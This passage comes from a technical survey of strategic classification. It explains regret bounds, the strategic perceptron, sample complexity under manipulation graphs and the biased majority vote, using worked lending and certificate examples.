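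The problem has two features, two classifiers and four kinds of agent. Agents can move by 0.1. Classifier h accepts an agent if the two features sum to at least 1, and classifier h′ accepts if the second feature is at most 0.25 plus half the first. The agents are:

| True features | Qualified? | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5) | no | 5% |
| (0.6, 0.6) | no | 15% |
| (0.8, 0.9) | yes | 5% |
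| (0.65, 0.3) | yes | 75% |

The error rate of each classifier depends on which one the agents were responding to:

| | Agents respond to h | Agents respond to h′ |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of h | 20% | 90% |
| Error rate of h′ | 5% | 25% |

The learner should publish h, which errs on 20% of agents, rather than h′, which errs on 25%. But when it publishes h, h′ appears from its records to err on only 5%. Over 10,000 rounds, h makes about 2,000 errors and h′ appears to make 500, so the external regret is about 1,500. If the learner switches to h′, it makes about 2,500 errors over 10,000 rounds, and h appears from the new records to err on 90% of agents, so the learner has no reason to switch back. Its external regret is then close to zero, but its Stackelberg regret grows by 500 every 10,000 rounds.

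Most of the 90% comes from the largest group, the qualified agents at (0.65, 0.3). Their two features sum to 0.95, so h would reject them at their recorded features, but they would have moved if the learner had published h.

Chen and colleagues also show that in some games the two measures do not conflict in this way. If an agent's response to the published classifier is always the worst possible report for the learner, Stackelberg regret is never larger than external regret, so keeping external regret low also keeps Stackelberg regret low. If the response is always the best possible report for the learner, Stackelberg regret is never smaller than external regret. Strategic classification mixes the two cases, because manipulation by unqualified agents hurts the learner and manipulation by qualified agents helps it. If only unqualified agents manipulate, as Dong and colleagues assume, the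 first inequality holds when regret is measured in classification errors. Even then, low external regret is hard to achieve, because the standard guarantees require that the data in a round do not depend on the classifier the learner has just picked.

### Cutting up the space of classifiers

To keep Stackelberg regret low, the learner has to know how other classifiers would have done on agents who never responded to them. Chen and colleagues show that it can often infer this. If an agent reports r, the true features lie within α of r, so any report the agent might have made to another classifier lies within 2α of r. A classifier whose boundary is further than 2α from r would have classified all these reports the same way. Since the learner also sees the agent's label, it knows whether that classifier would have been right. The learner can be unsure only about classifiers whose boundary is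 within 2α of r.

In the loan example, after a report of 60 the learner knows that every threshold up to 40 would have accepted this applicant and every threshold above 80 would have rejected them. It learns nothing about thresholds from 41 to 80. (A lender that also knows that applicants only ever move up, and only as far as they need to, can narrow the gap.)

The algorithm, Grinder, treats each linear classifier as a point in a space of weights. Every report cuts this space along two parallel planes, into classifiers that would certainly have accepted the agent, classifiers that would certainly have rejected it, and a strip between them. Over time the cuts divide the space into many small pieces, and all the classifiers within a piece have the same record so far. Grinder can therefore keep one weight per piece, although the number of classifiers is infinite. In each round it

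1. picks a piece at random, favouring large pieces and pieces with few estimated errors, and publishes a random classifier from within it;
2. observes the report and label, and makes the new cuts;
3. updates the estimated errors of all the pieces outside the strip, and lowers the weight of those that would have erred.

When Grinder updates a piece, it divides the error by the probability that the piece would receive an update in that round. This corrects for its learning about some pieces more often than others.

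If V is the volume of the whole space and v is the volume of the smallest piece after T rounds, the Stackelberg regret is at most of order

√( T · log(TV/v) · log(V/v) ).

Chen and colleagues also prove that for any learner some sequence of agents forces a regret of at least

(1/(9√2)) · √( T · log(V/v′) ),

where v′ is the volume of the smallest piece that the agents' true features produce. Apart from a logarithmic factor and the difference between v and v′, the bounds match.

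Both bounds depend on the data through the size of the smallest piece. If the reports take only finitely many values, the cuts eventually stop producing smaller pieces, and the regret grows like √T up to logarithms. But an adversary can keep the pieces shrinking. The sequence in the lower bound has log(V/v′) phases. Within a phase, all the agents have the same features, and their labels are so noisy that the learner needs many rounds to tell them apart from coin tosses. The features in the next phase depend on how the learner did. If there are as many phases as rounds, the smallest piece has a volume of about V/2^T, so the logarithm and the regret are both proportional to T. Real-valued thresholds are impossible to learn online for a similar reason, even when nobody manipulates, because an adversary can keep choosing midpoints. The agents in the lower bound do not manipulate either, although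 the learner cannot know this.

Grinder is also slow. Computing the exact volume of a high-dimensional piece is #P-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly. Even if volumes could be computed instantly, the running time would be of order T^d, so Chen and colleagues present Grinder as a result about what the available information allows.

They tested Grinder on simulated data because an evaluation requires the agents' true features. The agents had two features, centred on 0.7 for qualified agents and 0.4 for unqualified ones, with enough overlap that no linear classifier was perfect. Each run lasted 1,000 rounds, and they repeated it 30 times. The benchmark was EXP3, a standard algorithm that learns only about the classifier it has just published. Grinder did better than EXP3 in every case, but it needed an estimate of the probability that each piece would receive an update. It did worse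 when it had to learn these probabilities from past data than when it knew them exactly, and worse when agents could move further. It also did much better than a gradient method of the kind Dong and colleagues use, which has no guarantee here because the loss is not convex when agents care only about the decision.

### The strategic perceptron

Grinder's guarantee can be vacuous even if a perfect linear classifier exists. In *The Strategic Perceptron*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020) therefore look for a finite mistake bound in this realizable case. They start from the perceptron, which begins with all weights at zero and accepts an agent if w·x ≥ 0. It adds the agent's features to w after a wrong rejection and subtracts them after a wrong acceptance.

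Suppose that some line (or plane) through the origin separates the qualified agents from the unqualified ones, that every agent is at least a distance γ, the margin, from it, and that every agent's features are within a distance R of the origin. If nobody manipulates, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however long the sequence. The margin is essential because it prevents an adversary from placing agents ever closer to the boundary, which is how the midpoint sequence works.

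When agents can manipulate, the perceptron can keep making mistakes forever. The paper's example has three agents, A = (−1, 0), B = (0, −1) and C = (−0.5, −1), and only B is qualified. Each can move up to 0.5. A arrives once, and then B and C alternate.

| Round | Weights | Agent | Report | Decision | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | A | (−1, 0) | yes (error) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | B | (0, −1) | yes | (1, 0) |
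| 3 | (1, 0) | C | (0, −1) | yes (error) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | B | (0, −1) | no (error) | (1, 0) |

Round 5 repeats round 3, so the perceptron errs in every round from the third onwards. B and C are both recorded at (0, −1), B as qualified and C as unqualified, so no classifier can fit both records. Yet the weights (1, 0.5) would classify all three agents correctly, because B could then move far enough to be accepted, while A and C could not.

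Ahmadi and colleagues make two changes, the first of which is a stricter acceptance rule. An agent can move a distance of at most α, so the learner accepts a report only if it lies at least α beyond the line where w·x = 0. Agents who are truly on the positive side of that line can then move far enough to be accepted, and the others cannot. Similarly, if applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points, a lender that wants to accept everyone with a true score of at least 60 publishes a cutoff of 70.

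An agent who manipulates moves only as far as needed to be accepted, and so lands exactly on the decision boundary. The learner knows the direction of the move but not its length. To correct for this, when the learner wrongly accepts an agent exactly on the boundary, it moves the report back by the full distance α before subtracting it from w. It uses all other reports as they are.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that these corrected points are safe to learn from. Let w\* be the weights of the perfect classifier, scaled so that w\*·x is at least 1 for qualified agents and at most −1 for unqualified ones. The margin γ is then 1/|w\*|. The proof shows that w never points away from w\*, in the sense that w·w\* ≥ 0. Moving an unqualified agent back too far therefore only makes it look more clearly unqualified to w\*, and leaving a qualified agent's manipulation in place only makes it look more clearly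 qualified. The rest follows the classic argument:

- Each mistake raises w·w\* by at least 1, so after M mistakes w·w\* ≥ M.
- Each mistake raises |w|² by at most (R + α)², because no corrected point is longer than R + α and the update never goes in a direction that w already favours. So |w| ≤ (R + α)√M.
- Since w·w\* can never exceed |w||w\*|, M ≤ (R + α)√M · |w\*|.

Solving for M gives

M ≤ ((R + α)/γ)².

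With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the learner makes at most 225 mistakes, compared with at most 100 without manipulation. The paper assumes that agents move no further than R, so the bound is never more than four times the classic one. In the example with A, B and C, the corrected algorithm makes a single mistake, on A. The weights are then (1, 0), so B is exactly 0.5 from the bar and just reaches it, while C is too far away.

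The learner need not know α in advance. It can run the algorithm with a guess and correct the guess by binary search. The learner can tell that the guess is too high when an agent stops just short of the threshold, where no agent able to move the guessed distance would stop, and that it is too low when the number of mistakes exceeds the bound. The total number of mistakes is then of order (R/γ)² log(R/γ). The algorithm also tolerates agents whose reach differs by up to half the margin.

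If the separating line does not pass through the origin, the usual trick of adding a constant feature fails, because agents cannot manipulate that feature. Ahmadi and colleagues instead collect two honest reports. The learner accepts everyone until it makes a mistake, then rejects everyone until it makes another, so agents have no reason to manipulate their features in either phase. The separating line must cross the segment between the two misclassified agents, so the learner tries points on that segment as the new origin. This raises the mistake bound to the order of (R/γ)³.

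Another extension covers agents whose manipulation cost is set separately for each feature. These agents may all change the one feature that gives the largest gain per unit of cost, whatever the direction of w. If higher values of every feature help an agent, the mistake bound becomes ((d + 1)(R + α)² + 1)/γ², which grows with the number of features d. Here α is the furthest any feature can move.

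### Noise and margins

The proof requires that some linear classifier be perfect on the true features. Ahmadi and colleagues gave examples in which their algorithm fails when none is, and left this case open. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, which is mainly about mistake bounds on manipulation graphs, Ahmadi and colleagues later gave a randomized algorithm whose expected number of mistakes is at most

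2L + 2√T · R|w\*|,

where L is the total hinge loss of w\* on the agents' true features, and w\* can be any linear classifier. The hinge loss counts how far each agent falls short of the margin, so L is zero if w\* separates everyone with room to spare. The adversary has to fix the sequence of agents in advance. For R = 1 and |w\*| = 10, the second term is 2,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 20,000 in a million, so it falls from 20% to 2% of the decisions. The factor of 2 in front of L does not fade, so this is weaker than a guarantee of sublinear regret, even relative to the hinge loss.

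The strategic perceptron also does nothing to discourage manipulation. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, show that it may face infinitely many manipulations even though it makes finitely many mistakes. They look for the classifier with the largest margin on the true features, because a wide margin gives qualified agents less reason to manipulate. Suppose that applicants can inflate their scores by up to 10 points and that nobody's true score is between 50 and 65. If a lender publishes a cutoff of 65, applicants at 50 or below cannot reach it and those at 65 or above already meet it, so nobody manipulates. A cutoff of 61 works equally well, because only applicants between 51 and 60 could get in by cheating, and there are none. A cutoff of 70 also classifies everyone correctly, but qualified applicants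 between 65 and 69 have to inflate their scores.

After each decision, Shen and colleagues' learner uses the label to estimate the agent's true features, much as the strategic perceptron does. It then publishes the classifier with the largest margin on all the estimated points. These points depend on the classifiers already published and may not be separable even if the true ones are. Shen and colleagues give a condition that keeps them separable. They prove finite bounds on both mistakes and manipulations, and, if agents come from a suitable distribution, convergence to the true maximum-margin classifier with probability 1. A version that needs less computation makes one small update per round and has similar guarantees under further conditions. In tests on synthetic data and on data from a lending platform, the full version generally had the fewest mistakes and manipulations and came closest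 to the maximum-margin classifier. The version with small updates often beat the perceptron.

### When labels are scarce

All the algorithms so far receive the true label of every agent. Someone has to check whether a candidate was qualified, which can be expensive. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) lets the learner choose which agents' labels to request. It also allows a small share of labels to disagree with the best linear classifier.

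Their learner requests labels only for agents it rejects who are close to its boundary. Rejected agents report their true features, because manipulating without being accepted would waste effort. When the learner finds that it has rejected a qualified agent, it turns its weight vector towards that agent's features. Ignoring accepted agents loses no information, because the true features are uniformly distributed in a ball around the origin. An accepted agent on one side of the boundary therefore carries the same information as a rejected one at the opposite point.

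The learner works in stages. Each stage halves the angle between its weights and the best ones, and also narrows the band in which it asks for labels. About log₂(1/ε) stages are therefore enough to bring the excess error down to ε. The number of labels is of order

d · ln(1/ε) · (ln d + ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε)),

where 1 − δ is the probability of success. The number of mistakes beyond those of the best classifier has the same form, with the last bracket squared. A learner that sees every label needs a number proportional to 1/ε even without noise. For ε = 0.001 that factor is 1,000, while ln(1/ε) is about 7.

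Balcan and Beyhaghi say that this resolves the open problem about noise, but their setting is easier than the one in which Ahmadi and colleagues posed it. The agents arrive one by one, but they are drawn from a nearly uniform distribution rather than chosen by an adversary. The share of noisy labels must also be smaller than the target excess error ε by a logarithmic factor, so to get within one percentage point of the best classifier, the learner needs fewer than about one label in a hundred to be wrong.

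A bank could not use this algorithm, because the bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Zhao, Mao and Liang (2025), in *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback*, study a learner that sees every agent's reported features but only the labels of the agents it accepts. Rejected agents report honestly, so the learner has no labels for the agents whose features it can trust most. Accepted agents may have manipulated their features. Those far past the boundary have not, but their data help little in deciding where the boundary should be.

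Zhao and colleagues assume that a linear rule determines the labels, but that each label may be wrong with a probability that depends on the agent's features and stays below one half by a fixed amount (Massart noise). Their algorithm has regret of order √T, up to powers of log T, and its classifiers converge to the best one. The noise can affect a constant share of the labels, far more than Balcan and Beyhaghi allow. The regret grows much faster than the logarithmic number of extra mistakes in Balcan and Beyhaghi's work, but the regret per round still shrinks like 1/√T, so getting within ε of the best classifier on average takes on the order of 1/ε² agents.

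## 2021 to 2022: how many samples offline learning needs

Hardt and colleagues had worked out how many samples an offline learner needs when costs are separable. In 2021 two groups of researchers did the same for much more general kinds of manipulation, and both used the same reduction. The strategic loss of a classifier h is the ordinary loss of its induced classifier h̃. Choosing a classifier from a class H when agents manipulate is therefore the same problem as choosing one from the induced class H̃ when nobody does, so ordinary VC theory applies to H̃.

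### Counting errors after the agents move

Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, work with an arbitrary manipulation graph. In their first example, a learner that ignores manipulation fails however much data it has. The example has three feature vectors, a, b and c. Half the agents are at a and unqualified, and the other half are at b and qualified. An agent at a can present b, and an agent at b can present c.

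The usual method in learning theory is empirical risk minimisation, which chooses a classifier that makes the fewest errors on the sample. Here it may choose any classifier that rejects a and accepts b. Once that classifier is public, the agents at a present b, so the classifier is wrong about half the population. A classifier that accepts only c makes no errors, because agents at b can reach c and agents at a cannot.

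Zhang and Conitzer's correction is to use the graph to count errors after the agents have moved, as Hardt and colleagues did for separable costs, and to publish the classifier with the fewest. By the reduction, this works with a number of samples of order

(d_V(H̃) + log(1/δ))/ε²,

and no other learner can do better by more than a constant factor.

The method requires the learner to know the whole graph and to see unmodified features. In an early workshop version of the paper, Zhang and Conitzer justify the second requirement by arguing that each agent faces classification only once and so has no reason to mislead the learner. That argument fails if the sample comes from people who were responding to an older rule. In the published version, Zhang and Conitzer keep the assumption but concede that in many settings agents may have manipulated the sample too.

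### Easier, harder or impossible

The induced class can be much simpler than the original one. Suppose a charity wants to offer a product to people with low savings, and applicants can hide money but cannot invent it. If H contains every possible classifier, its VC dimension is infinite. But as with separable costs, anyone who has at least the lowest accepted amount can get accepted, so every classifier acts as a threshold and the induced class has VC dimension 1. The charity can find the best of these rules from a small sample, but any rule that accepts a poorer applicant also accepts every richer one.

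The induced class can also be much more complex than H. Take three agents and eight certificates, one for each possible group of the agents, including the empty group. An agent can present any certificate whose group includes them. Each classifier in H accepts one certificate and nothing else. Since no classifier accepts two certificates, H has VC dimension 1. If the learner accepts the certificate for agents 1 and 3, for example, those two are accepted and agent 2 is rejected. The eight classifiers produce all eight patterns of decisions on the three agents, so the induced class has VC dimension 3.

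The same construction works for any number of agents. With 1,000 agents, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the number of samples needed rises from about 400 without manipulation to about 100,000 with it, ignoring constants. With infinitely many agents and a certificate for every group, the induced class has infinite VC dimension, so no finite number of samples is enough. Without manipulation, H is still as easy to learn as a class of thresholds.

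In this example with n agents, each agent can present 2^(n−1) certificates. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2024 that the dimension can grow by a factor of at most about log k when each agent has at most k options, so large growth requires many options. If agents have infinitely many options, a much more ordinary form of manipulation can prevent learning. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) gives a class of VC dimension 1 on the real line that becomes unlearnable when every agent can move a fixed distance.

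### Classifiers that nobody wants to game

Zhang and Conitzer also consider a learner that publishes only incentive-compatible classifiers, which give no one a reason to manipulate. If such a classifier accepts x′ and an agent at x can present x′, it also accepts x. It therefore equals its own induced classifier, so the incentive-compatible members of H also belong to H̃. Their VC dimension is at most the smaller of VC(H) and VC(H̃).

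The graph alone also limits this dimension. If an agent at x can get to x′ by some chain of moves, no incentive-compatible classifier can reject x and accept x′. So if such classifiers can label a set of feature vectors in every possible way, no two vectors in the set are linked by a chain. Zhang and Conitzer call the size of the largest set with no two vectors linked this way the intrinsic VC dimension of the graph. For savings it is 1, because an applicant with more savings can always appear to have less. If the charity also records which of 50 regions an applicant lives in, and nobody can fake their region, the dimension is 50. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the charity then needs about 5,300 samples, ignoring constants, even if it considers every possible classifier.

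The learner loses nothing from the restriction if the graph is transitive, meaning that an agent who can present x′ can also present anything that an agent at x′ could. Suppose that an agent at x can present x′, and that h̃ accepts x′. An agent at x′ can then reach some x″ that h accepts. By transitivity, the agent at x can also reach x″, so h̃ accepts x. Every induced classifier is therefore incentive compatible, and the learner can publish h̃ instead of h and make the same decisions without giving any agent a reason to move. Economists call this the revelation principle. Zhang and Conitzer prove that it holds only for transitive graphs.

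Hiding savings is transitive, but raising a score by up to 10 points is not, because someone at 52 can present 62 and someone at 62 can present 72, but someone at 52 cannot present 72. Requiring incentive compatibility makes learning easier, but it can rule out all the good classifiers. For the lender in the earlier sections, the only incentive-compatible thresholds accept everyone or reject everyone. Both make errors on the five loan applicants, while a threshold of 70 makes none.

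### Agents who want different things

In Zhang and Conitzer's model, every agent wants a positive classification. Sundaram and colleagues instead give each agent a number r, the value it places on a positive classification, which can be negative. Their example is COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, when some people wanted a test and others avoided one for fear of losing income. An agent changes its features if doing so gets it the classification it prefers at a cost no greater than the absolute value of r. If all qualified agents want a negative classification and all unqualified agents want a positive one, the problem becomes adversarial classification, in which every agent tries to be misclassified.

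The strategic VC dimension, or SVC, is the largest number n for which there are n agents, each with features and a value of r, such that the classifiers in H can produce all 2ⁿ patterns of decisions once the agents have responded. Sundaram and colleagues prove that a learner that minimises strategic loss on the sample succeeds with at most

C · (SVC + log(1/δ))/ε²

samples, where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The proof treats r as one more feature. Each classifier h becomes a function that takes the pair (x, r) and returns the decision that this agent ends up with. These functions form an ordinary class whose VC dimension is the SVC, and the standard theorem gives the bound.

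With separable costs, the SVC of any classifier class is at most 2, as long as every agent prefers one label to the other. One of any two agents can reach everything the other can. If both want a positive label, the one with the longer reach gets it whenever the other does, so no classifier can give a positive label only to the one with the shorter reach. The same argument applies to two agents who both want a negative label. Any three agents include two who want the same label, so no class can produce every labeling of three agents.

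Learning can also be harder when r differs between agents. Sundaram and colleagues construct a case with n agents and a target for each group of agents, where each classifier accepts a single target. Agent i's cost is i to reach a target whose group includes it and i + 1 to reach any other. If a yes is worth the same to everyone, the choice of target affects the decision for at most one agent, because the others can reach either all the targets or none. But if a yes is worth exactly i to agent i, each agent can reach only the targets whose groups include it. The classifiers then produce all 2ⁿ patterns of decisions, although H has VC dimension 1.

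### Linear classifiers

Differences in r do not increase the number of samples needed to learn a linear classifier if everyone faces the same costs. Suppose there are d features, the cost of a move is a norm of the change, such as its length, and the weights w are scaled so that a move of cost 1 can change the score w·x + b by at most 1. An agent who wants a yes can raise its score by r, so it gets one if w·x + b ≥ −r. An agent who wants a no has a negative r and can lower its score by |r|, so it gets a yes only if w·x + b ≥ |r| = −r. In both cases, manipulation in effect adds a fixed bonus r to the agent's score. Fixed bonuses do not let linear classifiers produce every pattern on a larger set of agents, so the SVC is d + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. With ten features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 5,600 samples, ignoring constants, with or without manipulation.

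If some changes are free, the SVC is even lower. A linear classifier that gives any weight to a free feature gives every agent the outcome they want, so only classifiers that ignore the feature can separate agents. The SVC falls by one for each independent direction in which movement is free. For a college that judges applicants by exam marks and books, the SVC would be 2 instead of 3 if books were free.

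When costs vary from agent to agent, the SVC can be infinite, even with two features and all agents valuing acceptance equally. To show this, Sundaram and colleagues place n agents at the centre of a circle and mark 2ⁿ points on the circle, one for each group of agents. Agent i can reach any point in the polygon whose corners are the points for the groups that include i, together with their mirror images through the centre. Since the points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. If the learner accepts only what lies beyond that line, the agents in the corresponding group can get there and the rest cannot. Linear classifiers can therefore produce every pattern of decisions on any number of agents.

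The construction is artificial, since with 20 agents each polygon has about a million corners. It also requires that different agents can move easily in different directions. The finite bound covers agents who differ only in how far they can move, because a longer reach has the same effect as a larger r.

Sundaram and colleagues' learner needs more information than Zhang and Conitzer's. It receives the true features, label and value of r for every agent in the sample, along with the cost function, or each sampled agent's own cost function if costs vary. In the 2023 journal version, Sundaram and colleagues add that the learner does not need r for new agents. They think a learner could estimate r for the sample, but leave open how much estimation errors would matter.

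### Finding the classifier

A learner with enough samples still has to find the best classifier for them. For linear classifiers this is NP-hard in the agnostic case even without manipulation, so Sundaram and colleagues assume that some linear classifier makes no errors on the sample. The task is then easy if there is no manipulation. With manipulation and equal costs, the learner needs weights for which w·x + b ≥ −r for every qualified agent and w·x + b < −r for every unqualified one. Rescaling w adds the condition that its size is exactly 1, which standard convex optimisation methods can't handle, although they could handle a size of at most 1.

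The difficulty disappears if every unqualified agent wants a yes at least as much as every qualified agent does. The learner can then solve the easier problem, scale w up to size 1 and adjust b, and all the conditions still hold. This covers the usual case in which everyone values a yes equally, but not a lender with some applicants who would repay and want the loan more than some who would default.

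Sundaram and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary preferences by reducing to it the task of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They construct a sample in which each weight in w must take one of two opposite values, which determines the group that the corresponding number joins. The table gives their results for the main combinations of costs and preferences.

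| Costs | Who wants a yes | SVC | Finding an error-free classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | Unqualified agents at least as much as qualified ones | at most d + 1 | polynomial time |
| Same for all | Any pattern | at most d + 1 | NP-hard |
| Vary by agent | Unqualified agents want a yes, qualified ones a no | can be infinite | polynomial time |
| Vary by agent | Unqualified agents at least as much as qualified ones | can be infinite | NP-hard |

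The hardness results concern learners that minimise strategic loss on the sample. Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether another kind of learner could be fast.

### Counting harmless manipulation as an error

The ordinary strategic loss does not count the effort of qualified agents who must manipulate to be accepted. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, propose a stricter loss that does. A classifier incurs a loss of 1 on an agent if it mislabels the agent's true features, or if it rejects those features but the agent could move to features it accepts. To avoid a loss, it must accept qualified agents on their true features and reject unqualified agents on any features they can reach. This loss equals the ordinary strategic loss when only unqualified agents manipulate, as Dong and colleagues assume.

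The two losses can lead to different classifiers. Suppose agents have scores from 1 to 4, can raise them by one point, and are qualified if their true score is at least 3. Under strategic loss, a cutoff of 4 is perfect, because agents at 3 can reach it and agents at 2 cannot. Under the stricter loss, a cutoff of 4 produces errors on agents at 3, because they have to manipulate, and a cutoff of 3 produces errors on agents at 2, because they get in. If 5% of agents are at 2 and 30% are at 3, the learner publishes a cutoff of 3 and wrongly admits 5% of agents so that 30% don't have to manipulate. The stricter loss weights a needless manipulation the same as a wrong decision, which may not suit every institution.

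Lechner and Urner assume that the learner knows the graph and sees true features and labels. For each classifier, they take the set of labelled agents on which it suffers a loss. The VC dimension of this collection of sets gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed. In ordinary classification it also gives a lower bound, because it equals the VC dimension of H. Under the stricter loss it does not give a lower bound, as the certificates example shows. In that example the collection has VC dimension n, or infinite VC dimension if there are infinitely many agents. But if some classifier in the class has zero loss, about 300 samples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, however many agents there are. That classifier accepts a single certificate, so every qualified agent must already hold that certificate as their true features. The learner can therefore accept only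 the certificate held by a qualified agent in the sample, or reject everyone if the sample contains none.

Under strategic loss, the same class and graph are unlearnable when there are infinitely many agents, but Lechner and Urner prove that every class with finite VC dimension is learnable under their stricter loss. For each unqualified agent in the sample, their learner adds every feature vector that the agent could have presented, also labelled unqualified. It then builds a classifier that it can reconstruct from a small part of the data, which guards against overfitting. Lechner and Urner adapted this method from work on adversarial examples by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019). The learner may have to be improper, since for some classes of VC dimension 1 every proper learner fails, even in the realizable case. A proper learner that minimises the stricter loss on the sample succeeds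 if H has finite VC dimension and so does the collection of sets of agents with an incentive to manipulate under each classifier. Linear classifiers meet this condition when agents can move a fixed distance.

The guarantee is easier to achieve partly because it is weaker. Suppose that half of the agents in the certificate example are qualified. A classifier that accepts the certificate for exactly that half has zero strategic loss, but its stricter loss is 50% because every qualified agent has to present a certificate. Rejecting everyone also has a stricter loss of 50%. A learner can therefore match the best classifier in the class under the stricter loss without knowing anything about the agents, while under strategic loss it would have to find out which ones are qualified.

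### When the graph is only approximately right

Lechner and Urner also bound the loss when the learner uses a wrong graph. For a given classifier, two graphs differ on an agent if the agent could turn a rejection into an acceptance under one graph but not the other. The distance between the graphs is the largest share of agents on whom they differ for any classifier in H. The stricter loss of any classifier in H under the true graph is at most twice its loss under the assumed graph, plus this distance. The factor of 2 arises because the proof can count a rejected qualified agent twice, once as an error and once as someone with a reason to manipulate.

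Suppose the lender believes that applicants can add 10 points to their scores when they can really add 12. For a threshold t, the graphs disagree only about applicants at t − 12 and t − 11. If any two neighbouring scores together account for at most 3% of applicants, the distance between the graphs is at most 3%. A threshold with a 4% loss under the assumed graph then has a loss of at most 11% under the true one.

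The distance does not depend on labels, so a learner can estimate it without finding out who is qualified. Lechner and Urner show that a learner can also pick a good graph from a given set of graphs, using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², if a suitable VC dimension is finite. But each sample must list everything the agent could have presented. A lender, for example, would have to know every score an applicant could have reported, but its records show only the one the applicant did report.

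## 2023: mistake bounds on a manipulation graph

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023) studies the online setting for arbitrary manipulation graphs and a finite class H. The learner knows the graph but sees only the features that agents present. For example, a lender may know how applicants could change their files without knowing what any one of them has done. The adversary sees each published classifier before it picks the next agent.

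In the realizable case, every qualified agent can present features that the perfect classifier accepts, and no unqualified agent can. Halving would make at most log₂|H| mistakes without manipulation, but it can make a mistake in every round when agents manipulate.

### Halving on a star

A graph with a centre and k leaves shows this. An agent at the centre can present any leaf, while an agent at a leaf can present the centre but no other leaf. The class has k classifiers, where hᵢ accepts only leaf i. Once agents respond, hᵢ accepts the agents at leaf i and those at the centre, who move to leaf i. It rejects agents at the other leaves because they can't reach leaf i.

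Let k be at least 3, and let the same qualified agent at the centre arrive in every round. Halving publishes the majority vote, which rejects every point, because each leaf gets one vote out of k and the centre gets none. The agent therefore has no accepted point to move to, and the learner wrongly rejects it. The learner discards no classifiers, because each of the k would have admitted the agent, so it makes the same mistake in every round. The adversary can fix this sequence in advance, without reacting to the learner.

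Taking a majority vote of the induced classifiers, which describe who gets in after agents move, does not fix the problem. All k of them accept the centre, and only one accepts any given leaf, so the majority accepts the centre alone. Under that rule, agents at every leaf move to the centre and get in. The adversary can then force a mistake every round, indefinitely, by sending unqualified agents from the same leaf i. The learner could discard hᵢ if it knew where they came from, but it only sees them at the centre. It cannot safely discard any classifier, because the agent may have come from a leaf that the classifier correctly rejects.

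A third idea, to publish a classifier that produces the majority's outcome, fails because no classifier admits agents from the centre and nobody from the leaves. If it accepts the centre, agents at every leaf can get in. If it accepts a leaf, the agents at that leaf get in, and if it accepts nothing, the agents at the centre stay out.

| Published rule | Agents at the centre | Agents at leaf i | Agents at other leaves | Where the learner sees an agent from leaf i |
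|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept leaf i only (hᵢ) | in | in | out | leaf i |
| Reject everything | out | out | out | leaf i |
| Accept the centre only | in | in | in | centre |
| Accept every leaf | in | in | in | leaf i |

The last two rules admit the same agents, but when the rule accepts every leaf, agents at the leaves have no reason to move, so the learner can tell from a wrong admission which classifier to discard. If the learner rejects all the leaves, the adversary can always cause a mistake from which the learner gains no information, as in the first two attempts. The learner therefore has to accept leaves even though only one classifier in k accepts each one.

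### A vote biased towards yes

Ahmadi and colleagues turn this into a general algorithm, the biased majority vote. It keeps a list of candidates, initially all of H, and accepts a point if at least a fraction 1/(k+2) of them accept it. The candidates vote with their original labels, not their induced ones. After each mistake the learner shortens the list.

- If an unqualified agent got in by presenting v, the learner discards every candidate that accepts v. The agent was able to present v, so all of these candidates would have admitted it too. They make up at least 1/(k+2) of the list, because otherwise the learner would have rejected v. The perfect classifier stays, since it rejects everything an unqualified agent can present.
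- If the learner rejected a qualified agent, the agent did not move, so the learner is looking at its true features. The learner discards every candidate that rejects those features and all the alternatives. The agent had at most k+1 points to choose from, including its own, and the learner rejected them all, so each had less than 1/(k+2) of the votes. Together, fewer than (k+1)/(k+2) of the candidates accept any of them, so more than 1/(k+2) reject them all. The perfect classifier accepts at least one, so it stays.

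With k = 10 and 1,000 candidates, a point needs 84 votes to be accepted. If the learner rejects a qualified agent, each of the agent's 11 possible points had at most 83 votes. So at most 11 × 83 = 913 candidates accept at least one of those points, and the learner can discard the remaining 87 or more.

If the learner uses a fraction θ, a wrong admission removes at least θ of the list and a wrong rejection removes at least 1 − (k+1)θ. The choice θ = 1/(k+2) makes these two guarantees equal. With k = 0 this is one half, the ordinary halving rule. With θ = 1/2 and even one alternative per agent, the guarantee for wrong rejections drops to zero, and the star is an example where a wrong rejection can remove nothing.

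Every mistake leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/(k+2) of the list, and the perfect classifier always remains. After M mistakes,

|H| · (1 − 1/(k+2))^M ≥ 1, and therefore M ≤ (k+2) ln|H|.

For k = 10 and |H| = 1,000, the biased vote's bound is about 83 mistakes, compared with about 10 for halving without manipulation. A simpler learner that publishes one candidate after another, dropping each at its first error, could make 999 mistakes. For k = 10, the biased vote has the better guarantee once the class has more than about 50 members.

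On a star with ten leaves, each leaf gets one vote in ten, which is more than one in twelve, so the learner accepts all the leaves and rejects the centre. This rule is not in H, so the learner is improper. Agents at the centre are qualified and are accepted by moving to a leaf. Each wrong acceptance happens at some leaf i and removes hᵢ, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes.

Because k counts only the edges that leave a point, it does not depend on how many agents can present the same point. If a million people could forge the same diploma, each would have only one more alternative.

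### Where the bound is loose

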